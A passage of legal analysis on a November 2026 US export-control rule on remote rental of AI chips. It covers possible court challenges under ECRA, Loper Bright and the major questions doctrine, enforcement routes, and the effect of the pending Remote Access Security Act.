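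The fair notice defence is less certain for foreign operators because it rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court said in 2020, in a case about foreign aid groups, that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. A Malaysian company that has to defend itself before an American judge or agency would have a better claim to due process than one that only objects to the rule from Kuala Lumpur.

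### How a court could review the rule

A company cannot challenge the rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, because Congress exempted ECRA from that statute's judicial review provisions.

Despite the exemption, courts can still hear the narrower claim that BIS exceeded its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company challenged BIS's decision to put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, arguing that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington required the company to show that BIS had plainly gone beyond its authority and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. The company could not, and it lost its request for an order suspending the listing. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court stressed that such claims rarely succeed.

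Under that standard, a challenge to the licence requirement for sales would almost certainly fail. A challenge to the control on changes of use would probably fail too, because Congress did not define "end use" and so did not clearly forbid BIS's interpretation. A challenge to the requirement to license existing rentals has the best chance, but a company would have to show that the limits implied by the Act's definitions amount to a clear prohibition, and BIS would cite its general power to take necessary action. A court could therefore leave the rule in place even if it doubted that BIS had read the Act correctly.

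This also limits the effect of *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. But the Court based its decision on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act from which ECRA is exempt. A judge who asks only whether BIS broke a clear prohibition does not decide which reading of the statute is best.

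*Loper Bright* would matter more if BIS tried to punish someone. A criminal defendant can always argue that the statute does not cover the conduct. The government must also prove that the violation was wilful, which would be hard if the defendant was a company that had relied on BIS's letters. In a civil case, an administrative law judge hears the case first and the head of BIS makes the final decision. If the company still refused to pay a fine, the government would ordinarily have to sue to collect it.

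Judges hearing such a suit might well decide for themselves what the Act means. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts in civil enforcement cases ordinarily need not accept an agency's reading of a statute, although its reasoning relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act. The Court also said in *Loper Bright* that an agency's view deserves more respect if the agency formed it when the law was new and has held it consistently. BIS's view of cloud computing does not meet that standard, given its advisory opinions and its support for the Remote Access Security Act.

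A challenger would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine, which three justices relied on in the tariff case. This argument is stronger because BIS had long disclaimed control over the service, Congress was considering a bill to grant that control when BIS acted, and the contracts at stake are worth billions of dollars.

Still, the argument is weaker here than against President Trump's tariffs, which applied to imports from nearly every country. The November 2026 rule restricts one kind of hardware for customers from a limited group of countries, and BIS has licensed that hardware since 2022. Courts have also been reluctant to use the doctrine against the executive branch on national security. Justice Kavanaugh noted in a 2025 opinion that the Supreme Court had not applied it in that field.

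No company appears to have sued over the rule as of early December. Exporters have reason to avoid court because they need licences and goodwill from BIS, and a lawsuit might force them to reveal past sales. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider raising concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations, which would let them object without drawing attention to their own customers. The first test of the rule is therefore most likely to be a penalty case or a dispute over an expired deadline, perhaps after 17 February, when operators must have licences for existing rentals.

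### What a new statute would settle

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about future rentals. It would let BIS control a foreign company's use of a chip without showing that the chip had moved or that its end use had changed. BIS could therefore require a licence to continue an existing rental, and the start-up bought by a Shanghai company would no longer be a difficult case.

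If the Act became law, it would not automatically validate the November 2026 rule, because neither the House nor the Senate text approves the rule. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to make the required finding of risk, and BIS would probably have to revise the rule to rely on the new power. Under the narrower Senate version, BIS would still need its end-use argument for customers from countries such as Venezuela, or for providers that manage more of the software for their customers.

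The bill would have little effect on the dispute over past sales. Courts presume that a new statute does not apply to earlier conduct unless Congress clearly states that it does, and neither text contains such a statement. What "for an entity" meant in 2023 would still depend on the old regulation.

A new law could strengthen the companies' defence. According to WilmerHale, Congress has described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority under ECRA, and a seller accused of an unlicensed sale in 2024 would quote that description. Judges usually give little weight to what a later Congress thought an earlier law meant, and BIS could answer that Congress was only confirming an existing power. Congress could weaken the argument by stating in the bill that the new law implies nothing about BIS's earlier authority.

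The remote access provisions in the pending defence package could likewise restrict rentals from 2027. Unless the final text addresses earlier sales, the provisions would leave unclear whether a company that supplied a data centre in Malaysia or Japan in 2024 has anything to disclose.
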